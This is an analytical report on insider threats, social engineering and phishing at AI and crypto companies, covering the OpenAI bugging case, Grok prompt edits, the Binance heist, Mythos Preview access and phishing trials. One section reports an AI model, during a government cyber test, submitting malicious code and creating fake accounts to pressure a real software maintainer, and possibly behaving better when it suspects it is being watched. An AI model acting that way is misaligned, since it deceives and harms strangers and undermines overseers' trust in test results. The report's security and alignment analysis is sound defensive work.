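What OpenAI lost is still in dispute. In October the FBI agent wrote that nobody had been able to recover or decrypt any file on the device's memory card, so it was unclear whether the device had recorded anything. In November, prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. They said the files included dozens of recordings made at OpenAI throughout September, many of which captured discussions of "what may be trade secrets". Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) adds that he allegedly had AI-generated transcripts, sorted by date and content. Moon's *OpenAI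 employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026) reports that prosecutors also accuse him of uploading files to Dropbox and photographing confidential ones.

If Alfozan installed the device on 28 September, it can't have made the recordings from earlier that month. The chatbot requests for a second and a third unit don't explain those recordings either, because the requests date from 24 to 30 September. He either already had another recorder or used something as simple as a phone. In both cases, OpenAI would have caught only the last part of a longer operation.

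The defence says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or working as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors respond that their investigation isn't finished. Both can be true, because a recording can contain secrets even if there is no proof of what the person meant to do with it. Model weights do not appear in any of the published allegations.

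Alfozan faces one charge under the federal wiretapping law, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors have also described his links to Saudi Arabia at length, though such contacts are not crimes in themselves. According to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, they say he was in regular contact with a member of the royal family about AI projects there, and that a Saudi military official paid for Alfozan's wife and infant son to fly home in October.

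On 24 November Judge Alex Tse agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) quotes the judge's reason: "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now". The next day, prosecutors asked the court to send him back to jail as a flight risk. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gives 3 December as the hearing date.

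### Earlier warnings at OpenAI

Several former OpenAI employees told Reuters that the bugging case did not surprise them. The Reuters story, carried by AsiaOne as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), draws on five people familiar with the matter. They said staff had raised security concerns with senior leaders and the board since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, and that some came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with competitors.

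They complained mainly about open access inside the company. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. It also kept much of its research documentation on the code-sharing service GitHub and the messaging service Slack. The repository's size and disorder may once have given some protection by making it hard for a thief to find anything. AI agents can now search that much material quickly, so that protection is largely gone.

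OpenAI disputes part of this. It told Reuters that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository contains only part of its code and does not include the model weights. Its spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said the company invests heavily in defending itself against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions showed the security programme "doing its job". One of Reuters' sources said OpenAI had reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August, before anyone found the recorder.

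These accounts are probably broadly right, since five people agree on the main points and OpenAI said little in its reply about how open the shared repository was. It is harder to judge whether management ignored the warnings, because the sources are anonymous and employees who lose an internal argument may remember it as having been dismissed. Widmann's claim is also only partly convincing. Staff found the device quickly, within about two days, but if the November allegations are true, someone had been recording meetings for weeks.

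The warnings don't explain the bugging case either, because a company could restrict access to all its files and still have its plans recorded through a microphone. Open access is more relevant to the alleged copying of files, and it resembles Google's situation in the Ding case. RAND's security levels strictly limit how many people may copy the weights, but the complaint at both companies was about documents and code that a large part of the workforce could read.

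### Changes to Grok's instructions

In both of the 2025 incidents at xAI, according to the company, someone on its staff changed the behavior of a chatbot in public use by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions that the company gives the model before each conversation. Neither incident involved theft. Editing a system prompt doesn't require retraining the model or access to its weights. Adding one sentence in plain English may change the chatbot's answers to everyone within minutes.

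In February 2025, users found a line in the instructions for Grok, xAI's chatbot, telling it to ignore sources that accused Donald Trump or Elon Musk, xAI's owner, of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had added the line without asking anyone for confirmation, believing it would help. xAI removed it after users complained. If Babuschkin's account is right, a single employee with editing rights could change what the public saw without anyone else's approval.

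The incident in May was more serious. For several hours, Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said in a public statement that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. By then xAI had a review process for such changes. It acknowledged in the statement that the person had circumvented this process, but did not name them or explain how they had done so.

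Users noticed both changes before the company mentioned them. This is typical of this kind of misuse, because everyone who talks to an altered chatbot can see the result. A subtler change would have been harder to spot. If the prompt had told Grok to slant its answers slightly, and only when users asked about South Africa, few users would have had anything to compare those answers with.

Nobody took data in either incident, as far as xAI has disclosed. The incidents harmed users who received skewed answers and made later answers harder to trust. xAI announced no criminal complaint. It promised further checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock and began publishing its system prompts. Publishing the prompts is useful, though readers can't verify that they are the ones in use.

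Whether these incidents count as insider misuse depends on what the person knew. An employee who sincerely thought a change was within their job made a mistake, and Babuschkin's description of the February incident fits that reading. Someone who bypasses a review in the middle of the night probably knows that the company hasn't allowed the change. However, the only public account comes from xAI, which had an obvious interest in blaming one person. The February instruction shielded Musk from criticism, and the May one concerned a subject he had often posted about. No public evidence shows that he ordered either change, but outsiders can't check who did. The same problem arises whenever the suspect may be acting for the people who run the investigation.

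### What the known cases leave out

No theft of model weights has been disclosed in any of these cases. In the contractor case at Anthropic, outsiders reportedly gained the ability to use Claude Mythos Preview, not a copy of its weights. The lack of disclosed thefts is only slightly reassuring. Controls on weights may be working, or thieves may prefer documents and conversations, which are easier to take and often just as useful. Insiders may also have taken weights without anyone noticing, or a company may have noticed and not disclosed it.

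There are too few cases to choose between these explanations. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Employee Sent Over 100 Confidential Files* (2026) describes another alleged theft, by an employee who left OpenAI for Apple and, OpenAI says, sent himself files about an unreleased device. With the Ding and Alfozan cases, that makes three. If half of all insider thefts at AI companies involved weights, three cases picked at random would still include no theft of weights one time in eight, and these three are far from a random sample.

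No one in these cases switched off a misuse filter, a sandbox or another technical safeguard either. The change to Grok in May comes closest, because the person who made it bypassed a review meant to prevent such edits. It also suggests how an insider could disable a safeguard. Companies often put instructions about refusing harmful requests in the system prompt, and someone who can insert a political opinion there can presumably delete those instructions. The classifiers that companies like Anthropic run alongside the model would still be in place, so the damage would depend on how much of the protection relied on the prompt alone. Ding did not need to disable anything, because he used ordinary applications in ways that the monitoring apparently was not set up to detect.

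The way each case surfaced shows that many others may have gone undetected. Google searched its records thoroughly after Ding had advertised his start-up to investors. OpenAI staff found a physical object. Users of X could see that Grok was behaving strangely. The files that allegedly went to the future Apple employee came to light months after his last day in June 2026, in a forensic investigation for a lawsuit that Apple had brought against OpenAI on other grounds. OpenAI might never have looked if Apple had not sued. Apple says it has been unable to find any confidential OpenAI information, and the court has made no findings.

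An insider who copies files slowly, keeps them at home and never tries to raise money leaves none of these traces, so the known cases probably over-represent clumsy insiders. Better monitoring of uploads might well have caught Ding, but it might not catch someone more patient.

Companies also decide which incidents to disclose, and they tend to disclose them when others already know. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for interfering with the training of an AI model, but only after rumours had spread online. OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives them a further reason to settle such matters quietly. Delaney and colleagues propose regular confidential reports to regulators, which would reveal some of the hidden incidents, but only those that the company itself had detected.

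Prosecutors also choose which cases to bring. Both criminal cases here are against foreign nationals, and officials presented both as matters of national security. When Alfozan was arrested, the director of national intelligence spoke of winning a "super intelligence race", and the FBI director called protecting such technology one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. The dispute over the former OpenAI employee who returned to Apple is so far a civil case between two American companies.

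A hypothetical example shows how much this could distort the picture. Suppose 1,000 insiders take confidential files, and 100 of them have links to a foreign state. If prosecutors charge half of those 100 but only 2% of the other 900, they will charge 50 people with foreign links and 18 without. Nearly three-quarters of the defendants would then have foreign links, compared with a tenth of the people who took files. Prosecutors may have good reasons to put state-backed theft first, but a company that relied on the resulting headlines and screened its staff for foreign links would miss most of the people who take files.

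## Case reports: deceived staff and contractor access

Linwei Ding misused access that Google had given him. An outsider has to obtain such access, usually by deceiving an employee or going through a supplier. In October 2026 hackers did this to the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and stole about $6.3 billion, perhaps the largest theft ever. Binance isn't an AI company, but the hackers used one of its internal AI tools in the attack, so the case gives some idea of what such tools add to an old method.

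### The fake job interview at Binance

Nearly everything public about the break-in comes from a report Binance published five days after the theft. As Greig (2026) recounts in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, the campaign began in June, when an engineer tried to install a popular AI coding tool and downloaded malicious software. The engineer worked on Binance's wallets, the systems that hold and move its cryptocurrency. Binance noticed the infection, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but by then the hackers had learned what the engineer did and who else was on the team.

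In September the hackers targeted a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) gives the fullest account. Someone posing as a project director wrote to the engineer on a genuine job-hunting platform. In the first interview, a fake HR representative shared a social media account with personal photos and videos to win his trust. Near the end of the second interview, the hackers told him to download an assignment onto his work computer. The assignment contained malicious code, which Binance's security software missed.

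On 20 October the hackers used this computer and the internal AI tool to take over the computers of two engineers who worked on the wallets. One was the engineer from June, whose computer stored a permission to deploy new software. On 29 October, working from the other engineer's computer, the hackers used that permission to run a program that made Binance's wallet system send them the money.

*Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds* (Martin, 2026) reports that Binance said on the first day it had found no evidence that the wallets' secret keys had leaked. The thieves could apparently get a legitimate system to use the keys, so they didn't need to steal them. Likewise, someone can misuse a restricted AI model without copying its weights.

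The two downloads were the human steps, and Binance contained the first. Every failure after the September download was technical: the security software did not recognise the code, one engineer's computer could be used to reach two others, a laptop held a powerful permission, and the wallet system carried out instructions from a program it should have blocked. Binance's chief executive, Richard Teng, correctly said the theft did not come from "one mistake or one breach", but an attack with so many steps also gave the company many chances to stop it.

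It is hard to blame the second engineer much. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, points out that a coding interview normally involves building something, running it on your own machine and using outside code. A fake employer can have a website, a careers page and plausible staff profiles. Segal thinks anyone who offers a reliable way to spot a fake employer is guessing.

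Segal recommends running unfamiliar code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user deletes afterwards. Of all the possible changes, this one would most clearly have stopped the attack, because the malicious code would have been confined to a machine with nothing on it. It also works even if the engineer suspects nothing. But the company would have to enforce it, since an engineer hurrying through an interview may not bother. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Muncaster that developers' laptops are among the hardest devices to lock down without getting in the way of the work.

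Protections that still work after a hacker takes control of an engineer's computer might have been worth more over time. Binance says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean attempts in 2026 before one succeeded. If all 58 had been independent and equally difficult to stop, Binance would have needed to let through no more than about one in 1,100 such attempts to have a 95% chance of stopping them all. No training programme is likely to achieve that, so it makes sense to plan for an attempt that succeeds.

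Binance hadn't planned well enough for the theft. It said it lost valuable time because it had to work out on the spot how to revoke the hackers' access. The first transfers took almost $400 million, so about 94% of the loss came after them. Most of the money left in about 20 minutes, which gave staff very little time to understand an alert and act on it. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*, a Reuters story, the hackers were still taking funds nearly four hours after they started. An automatic hourly limit on transfers from the wallet system would not have depended on anyone reacting. But the hackers might have found a way around such a limit, since Binance says they used an "advanced transaction-authorisation method".

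At least 20 days passed between the interview and the hackers' next known move. Segal notes that an employee who starts to worry that an interview was fake has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting they looked for another job on a company laptop. He doesn't know whether this happened at Binance. He suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone for reporting such a mistake, which would cost them almost nothing and help against any lure that embarrasses its victim.

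### How much AI had to do with it

Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, blamed AI. "AI is just making hacking so much easier now," he told Yahoo Finance, in a remark relayed in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, makes a more careful version of the argument. He concedes that there is no evidence that AI agents carried out the attack. But he thinks the speed of the theft, and the way the thieves spread the money over thousands of wallets, suggest that they at least used AI to improve their methods. Security experts also believe that North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people, according to Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*. (The FBI attributes the theft to a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.)

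This is weak evidence that AI made the theft possible. Elliptic, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, said the thieves moved money to a new wallet every 25 seconds, which an ordinary script can do. North Korean groups have also used fake job interviews for years. The experts' belief is about the hackers' general habits rather than this attack. The founder of a company that has just lost billions also has an interest in making the attack look hard to resist.

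AI could most plausibly have helped with the fake employer. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, says it is unclear whether the hackers generated the personal photos and videos with AI. Landymore also says the second interview took place over text, while Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, describes a video call with the supposed chief executive. AI-generated video would have been useful in that interview only if it was a video call, and Binance has not said that the hackers used any.

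Segal takes nearly the opposite view to Zhao. "The new thing here is not that the attacker had AI," he told The Jerusalem Post. "It is that the victim did." He thinks every other step was classic hacking and that "none of it required a model". He has a commercial interest too, since Cybore sells a system that detects suspicious activity in video calls, but his main advice is to stop relying on detection, which does little to promote that product.

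Segal's reading fits the published facts better, but it doesn't rule out that the attackers used AI. Hackers may use AI for work they could have done by hand because it is cheaper, and the lower cost leads to more attempts. The effect would be visible in the number of attacks on a company rather than in the details of any one attack. Binance's figure of 57 could be evidence of this if the company also published figures for earlier years.

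The importance of the internal AI tool is also uncertain. Published accounts say the hackers used it to reach the two wallet engineers' computers, but don't explain what the tool did or why it was able to do it. The hackers might have reached the computers without it. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests it considered the old ones inadequate.

The underlying problem is likely to recur at other companies. An internal assistant is useful because it can search files, run programs and reach other systems for employees. A hacker who takes over an employee's computer can use the assistant in the same way. The assistant may also comply with requests that would make a colleague suspicious, as OpenAI's internal agent allegedly did for Alfozan. The obvious remedy is to give the assistant no more access than the employee has, and to require a second person's approval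 before it changes anything on someone else's computer.

Landymore's headline overstates the role of "vibe coding", or writing software by describing it to an AI system, when it offers this as a third explanation for the theft. The first engineer wanted to install an AI coding tool in June, but a fake copy of any popular program would have worked as bait. Binance also caught that infection, but the hackers had learned from it which people to target. Only a few engineers have direct access to the wallets, according to a person familiar with the incident who spoke to Reuters. Restricting access this way is good practice, but it makes a list of those engineers very valuable to an attacker.

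### Mythos Preview and a contractor's credentials

No published account of the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 mentions anyone being deceived. Anthropic had offered the model only to 11 named partners (including Apple, Google and Microsoft) and about 40 other organisations, so that they could secure their own systems. The people who reportedly gained access on the day of the announcement belong to a private chat group that hunts for information about unreleased models.

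Anthropic confirmed very little of this. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) quotes the company's statement that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. It did not say who had gained access, how, or what they had used the model for.

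The rest comes from Bloomberg, which relied on a person familiar with the matter and on documents it had seen. The person said the group used the credentials of a member who worked for the contractor, which evaluates Anthropic's models. The leaked details that helped the group guess the model's web address came from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training company. The person also said the group had used the model regularly, but never for cybersecurity, and had access to other unreleased Anthropic models.

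The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, so it very probably had access to Mythos Preview. But readers have to rely on one person, who may well be close to the group, for the claims about what it did with the model in the two weeks before the demonstration and about the other unreleased models.

If the account is right, a contractor's employee used work credentials, or let others use them, for something the contractor had presumably not allowed. This would be insider misuse at a supplier. The access would also have depended on two technical steps, since someone had to guess the server's address and the server had to let them in. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) attributes the failure to a gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and those of the vendor.

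Checking at every request whether the user was allowed to use Mythos Preview would probably have blocked the group. They had to guess the address, which suggests that nobody had given it to the contractor's employee. The employee therefore probably had no permission to use the model. If the employee did have permission, the check would also have had to cover the device, for example by requiring a physical security key. The friends could then not have used the credentials from their own computers, but the employee could still have run the model for them.

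Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, drew a broader lesson, telling SiliconANGLE that "access controls are a policy, not an architecture and policies fail". This seems too sweeping, because a rule that a server enforces on every request is part of the architecture. Relying on outsiders not to know an address is much weaker protection, especially when a company's addresses follow a pattern.

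On Bloomberg's account, a shorter list of partners would not have helped, because the reported route went through a company that tests Anthropic's models, and nobody has said that this company was one of the partners. A company that counts the people with access to a model should include its suppliers' staff. The security executive David Lindner told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak became more likely with every organisation Anthropic added, which is sound as a general rule. He also guessed that if a random online group could get in, China already had, but he offered no evidence for this.

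The group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published its story on 21 April, two weeks after the announcement. It had avoided offensive tasks, reportedly so that nobody would notice. This tactic could defeat much of AI companies' monitoring, which looks for harmful requests. An unauthorized user who asks only harmless questions looks like any other customer and can still ask harmful ones later. To catch such a user, a company has to monitor who is using the model as well as what they ask.

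### A text message to one of OpenAI's suppliers

The breach of Mixpanel in November 2025 did less damage. Mixpanel records how people use its customers' websites, and OpenAI used it on the site where developers manage their access to OpenAI's models. Mixpanel said that it detected a text-message phishing campaign on 8 November. An attacker got into part of its systems and exported a set of customer data.

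OpenAI told its customers about the breach on 26 November, in *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025). The exposed data included the names and email addresses on developers' accounts, their approximate locations, and details of their browsers. OpenAI said the breach did not expose conversations, passwords, API keys or payment details, and that nobody had broken into its own systems. It stopped using Mixpanel.

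Someone at Mixpanel presumably responded to a text message, but the company has not explained how that led to the export, which was the main technical step. Physical security keys might have stopped the attack if the attacker obtained a password, but they would not have helped if an employee had installed harmful software.

OpenAI could have protected its customers by sending Mixpanel a random number for each user instead of a name and an email address. OpenAI could still have studied how people used its site, and the thief would have had little of value. OpenAI could have made this change itself, whereas it could not train Mixpanel's staff.

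The stolen data includes the names and addresses of people who build software on OpenAI's models, so it could help attackers with spear phishing. OpenAI warned its customers to expect convincing fake messages. One successful message could give an attacker a developer's API key, and Anthropic's safeguards report lists using a stolen key as one way to avoid its misuse filter. No public evidence links the Mixpanel data to such a theft.

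### Claude Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

In July 2026, the AI model Claude Mythos 5 carried out social engineering itself while the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was testing its cyber abilities. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes the project accepts. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

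People have used this tactic before. In 2022 several accounts, probably fake, pressed the overworked maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, to share control of it. The person who gained control later added a backdoor into other people's computers, which an engineer discovered by chance in 2024. That operation took more than two years. A model that can create its own fake supporters could put the same pressure on many projects at once with little effort.

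The institute later replayed the scenario to find out why the model had behaved this way, and reported the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The model attacked no less often when the researchers told it that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. When they asked it separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. Ignorance therefore doesn't explain its behaviour well, although the model may not have believed the researchers and may still have taken the maintainer for part of a simulation.

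Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also stated more often that they were being tested. The improvement may therefore reflect greater honesty, or better behavior when the models suspect that they are being watched.

The human step in this case was the maintainer's decision about the code. The test's design allowed the technical steps, since the institute had left internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. Cutting off internet access would have prevented the incident, because the model could not have contacted anyone outside, but this is less practical in ordinary use because many AI agents need the internet to do their work. Maintainers can partly protect themselves by judging only the code and ignoring how many accounts ask for a change, though a volunteer with little time may find that difficult.

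The test shows that a current model can choose to deceive and pressure a stranger without being told to target that person. It provides little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use, where the safeguards are normally on.

### Attempts that failed

Companies seldom disclose failed attacks. Binance revealed 57 earlier attacks that had failed only when it explained the theft that followed them. It said they involved fake job offers, malware disguised as developer tools, compromised browser extensions and malicious video-conferencing software, but gave no details of individual attempts. It also didn't say how many failed because an employee became suspicious and how many because software blocked them.

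Companies may keep most details of even successful attacks private. Bybit, another cryptocurrency exchange, has finished reviewing a hack that cost it about $1.4 billion but will not release the full findings, according to EconoTimes' *Bybit Completes About $1.4 Billion Hack Review, Keeps Findings Private* (2026). Its chief technology officer, Rockman Zhang, said more technical detail could help attackers, including those who targeted Binance. This is a fair concern, but a company could describe the human steps in an attack without revealing much that is new, since the industry already knows about tactics such as fake job interviews.

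Without records of the failed attacks, it is hard to tell which layer of protection was weak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hackers send 1,000 engineers a fake job offer, 50 of them download the malicious assignment, and security software blocks 49 of those downloads. Staff have stopped 95% of the attempts, and the software has stopped 98% of the rest. If instead 20 engineers download the assignment and the software blocks 19 of the downloads, staff have stopped 98% and the software 95%. In both cases one engineer's computer is infected and the published case report would be identical, so a company reading it could not tell whether to spend money on training or on software.

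Counts of failed attempts, sorted by what stopped them, would settle this. Binance presumably has such records for its 57 and could publish totals without revealing how its defences work. Mock phishing trials can supply some of the missing data, because the organisers know how many people received each message and how many ignored it.

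## Field experiments: phishing and staff training

Mock phishing trials can measure how often people click on messages written by AI, and whether training makes them click less. The largest trials described here took place at a university, a health system and a logistics and finance company. None took place at an AI developer, so the exact percentages may not apply there.

### How often people click on AI-written phishing

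The best-known figures come from a small experiment in December 2024. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) randomly divided 101 people into four groups and sent each group a different kind of email. The click rate was 12% for an ordinary scam email, 54% for an email by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI tool produced by itself, and 56% for AI emails with some human help. The tool searched the web for information about each target, wrote a profile and composed a message to fit it. The information it found was accurate and useful in 88% of cases.

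With about 25 people in each group, these percentages are rough. A result of 54% is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 72%, so the experiment can't show whether the AI tool was as good as the experts. The comparison was also uneven because the tool wrote a separate email for each person, while the experts wrote one for their whole group. The experts' email offered a research collaboration, which would appeal to students and academics.

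These volunteers probably clicked more than employees would. They had responded to campus flyers and university mailing lists in return for a $5 gift card, and had stated their affiliation and field, which gave the tool a correct starting point. The researchers did not mention phishing but said they would send targeted marketing emails, so the volunteers had little reason to be suspicious when strangers wrote to them about their interests.

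*Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), published in a journal in June 2026, reports the same figures, which can make them look newer than they are. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 56 papers on AI-written phishing, cites an industry figure of up to 54% for AI-enabled phishing operations, against roughly 12% for traditional campaigns. These numbers match the volunteer experiment so closely that they probably come from it rather than from a measurement of real attacks.

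A much larger experiment produced lower rates. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent mock phishing emails to 7,741 staff addresses at TU Braunschweig, a German university. They found public information linked to 4,010 of the addresses. For most of these, a program read the top five search results, wrote a profile of the person, picked a plausible sender such as a conference organiser, and composed an email. The program used small open models on the researchers' own hardware and cost less than three cents per email.

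| Kind of email | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 (10.4%) |
| Personalised by a human | 99 | 24 (24.2%) |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 (3.7%) |
| Generic, written by a human | 1,918 | 79 (4.1%) |

(The paper gives 10.0% for the first row because it divides by the 3,310 emails sent.)

Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost tripled the click rate. This overstates the effect, because most of the generic emails went to people with no public information, who seem to click less. Among people with public information, 32 of the 547 who received a generic email clicked, or 5.9%. Compared with that rate, personalisation multiplied the click rate by about 1.8, which is still a large increase for a cost of three cents.

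A senior phishing researcher wrote the personalised human emails, spent seven minutes on each, and did more than twice as well as the AI. With only 99 recipients, the true rate could be from about 17% to 34%, but even the low end is well above the AI's result. This seems to contradict the 2024 experiment, where the AI matched the experts. One likely reason is that the human in Braunschweig wrote a different email for each person. Another is that the models there were weaker than the best available; ChatGPT wrote better profiles when the researchers tried it on a few consenting people.

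An attacker with a leading model might therefore do better than 10%. The university had also warned its staff a week before the first email that an exercise was coming, which probably lowered the rate further. On the other hand, it let the emails through its spam filter, but this probably made little difference, because the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it.

More information about a target did not make the AI's emails more effective. Staff with the longest profiles clicked 6.3% of the time, compared with more than 12% for everyone else. When the models had a lot of material, they paraphrased it and moved away from the specific facts that make a message feel personal. People with large public profiles may also be more wary, although their responses to the generic emails did not clearly show this.

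### What makes a message believable

Some researchers ask people to rate phishing messages instead of sending any. The researchers can then ask participants to explain their ratings, but the ratings don't measure how many people would click.

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 US workers for details of their jobs and used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to write phishing emails based on those details. When an email mentioned only the workplace, participants rated it 56.6 out of 100 for how convincing it was and said they would open the link 32% of the time. When the model also had their name, job title, duties, a coworker and a shared project, the rating rose to 64.3 and participants said they would open the link 43% of the time.

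Participants knew that all the messages were simulated phishing, yet they chose to open the link far more often than the staff in Braunschweig clicked, so their answers are a poor guide to real click rates. The differences between the versions are more informative because the same people judged every version.

Details made a message more believable when they matched the person's ordinary work, but wrong or vague details had the opposite effect. One participant rejected a message because "I don't do lesson plans". Requests for passwords or sensitive documents also made people suspicious, as did the use of email for something a colleague would normally say by phone or in a chat. Of 62 comments on the choice of channel, 58 were negative. Urgency, a standard warning sign in security courses, made messages more believable about as often as it made them less believable. The model had accurate details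 because the participants supplied them, and an attacker who has to search for such details will make more mistakes.

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) used public Instagram posts instead. Five AI models wrote nearly 18,000 emails aimed at 200 users, and 10 to 15 posts per person were enough to write them. The researchers never sent these emails. Of 70 online participants, some rated a sample of the AI emails and the others rated real phishing. On a five-point scale of suspicion, the AI emails averaged 2.75 and the real phishing 4.44. The AI emails scored slightly lower than the genuine business emails shown with them, which averaged 3.11.

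This comparison probably makes the AI look better at phishing than it is. The real phishing came from a database of reported messages, which are likely to be the more obvious ones. The raters also weren't the people the emails targeted, so they would not notice that a typical email contained only one or two true details about its target and many invented ones. The target might notice, and the workers Francia and colleagues surveyed often lost trust in a message over a single wrong detail.

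### Two large trials of training

UC San Diego Health, a large medical organisation, tested the two usual kinds of training, an annual security course and short lessons that appear when someone clicks on a mock phishing link. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports the results for 19,789 employees. Over eight months in 2023, the organisation sent each employee one mock phishing message a month, drawn from a set of ten.

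The study randomly assigned employees to five groups of about 3,950. Control-group employees who clicked a phishing link saw only an error page. In the other four groups, those who clicked saw a lesson, either a fixed page of advice or an interactive exercise with questions. Each format came in a general version and a version about the email the person had just fallen for.

The annual course had no detectable effect. Employees who had taken it within the past month clicked about as often as those who were overdue to repeat it. Because everyone has to take the course, the trial had no untrained group and can't rule out a small, permanent benefit from taking it at all, but it is evidence against the idea that a yearly refresher helps.

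Training staff after they clicked a phishing link lowered the average click rate by 1.7 percentage points. This reduction is unlikely to be due to chance, but an attacker could change the click rate much more by choosing a more convincing message. Only 1.8% of recipients fell for a request to reset an Outlook password, while 30.8% fell for a notice about vacation policy.

The lessons also came too late for many people, because employees see a lesson only after they fall for a mock email. About 10% of employees clicked in the first month, and by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once. Hundreds avoided seven mock emails and then fell for the last one. Someone who has avoided the mock emails may therefore receive a real phishing email without having had any lesson.

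More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Earlier laboratory studies may have had more encouraging results because participants spent longer on the training. In one study, volunteers spent 15 minutes on it.

The one better result came from interactive lessons. People who completed one were about 19% less likely to click on a later message than people who saw one without finishing it. However, employees chose whether to finish, and those who did may already have been more careful. Ho and colleagues reply that people who finished the fixed pages showed no such advantage, so a difference in character can't easily explain the whole effect. This is reasonable but not decisive, because finishing an interactive lesson meant answering every question, while finishing a fixed page took only a click. The people who finished interactive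 lessons may therefore have been more conscientious than those who finished fixed pages. Even if every employee finished an interactive lesson and the whole effect was real, about a quarter of staff would still click on a message that used to fool 30%.

Similar training appeared to do harm in an earlier trial. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months. If employees in one half did something dangerous, such as entering a password on a fake site, they saw a training page, which they were free to ignore. This half went on to click 3,593 times in total, against 3,087 for the half without training. One possible reason is a false sense of security. In a survey afterwards, which only 151 people completed, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe.

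Warnings at the top of suspicious emails worked much better. Participants who saw no warnings took 2,994 dangerous actions, compared with 998 in an equally large group who saw a short warning. Adding the reasons for suspicion made no significant difference. But the company put warnings only on its mock emails. In normal use they would also appear on harmless messages, and people might learn to ignore them. Warnings also require software to detect the suspicious message, and the filter in Braunschweig flagged almost none of the mock emails.

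The same Zurich research group later found a small benefit from training. Ho and colleagues recount that it was no larger than the benefit of emailing people about the consequences of failing another test. If most of the value lies in reminding people that phishing exists, an occasional short message would be a cheaper reminder.

### Many targets, one click

An attacker who wants to get into a company often needs only one employee to make a mistake. If *n* employees receive a message and each clicks independently with probability *p*, then:

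chance that someone clicks = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each of 100 employees has an independent 2% chance of clicking on a phishing message, the chance that at least one clicks is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. Halving each employee's chance to 1% lowers that only to 63%. To get it below 5%, each employee would have to click on fewer than about one message in 2,000.

The training in San Diego reduced the click rate by far less than half. Suppose a message fools 10% of untrained staff and 8.3% of trained staff, a difference of 1.7 points. In a company of 100, the chance that at least one person clicks is above 99.9% with or without training. In a team of 20, training lowers that chance only from 88% to 82%.

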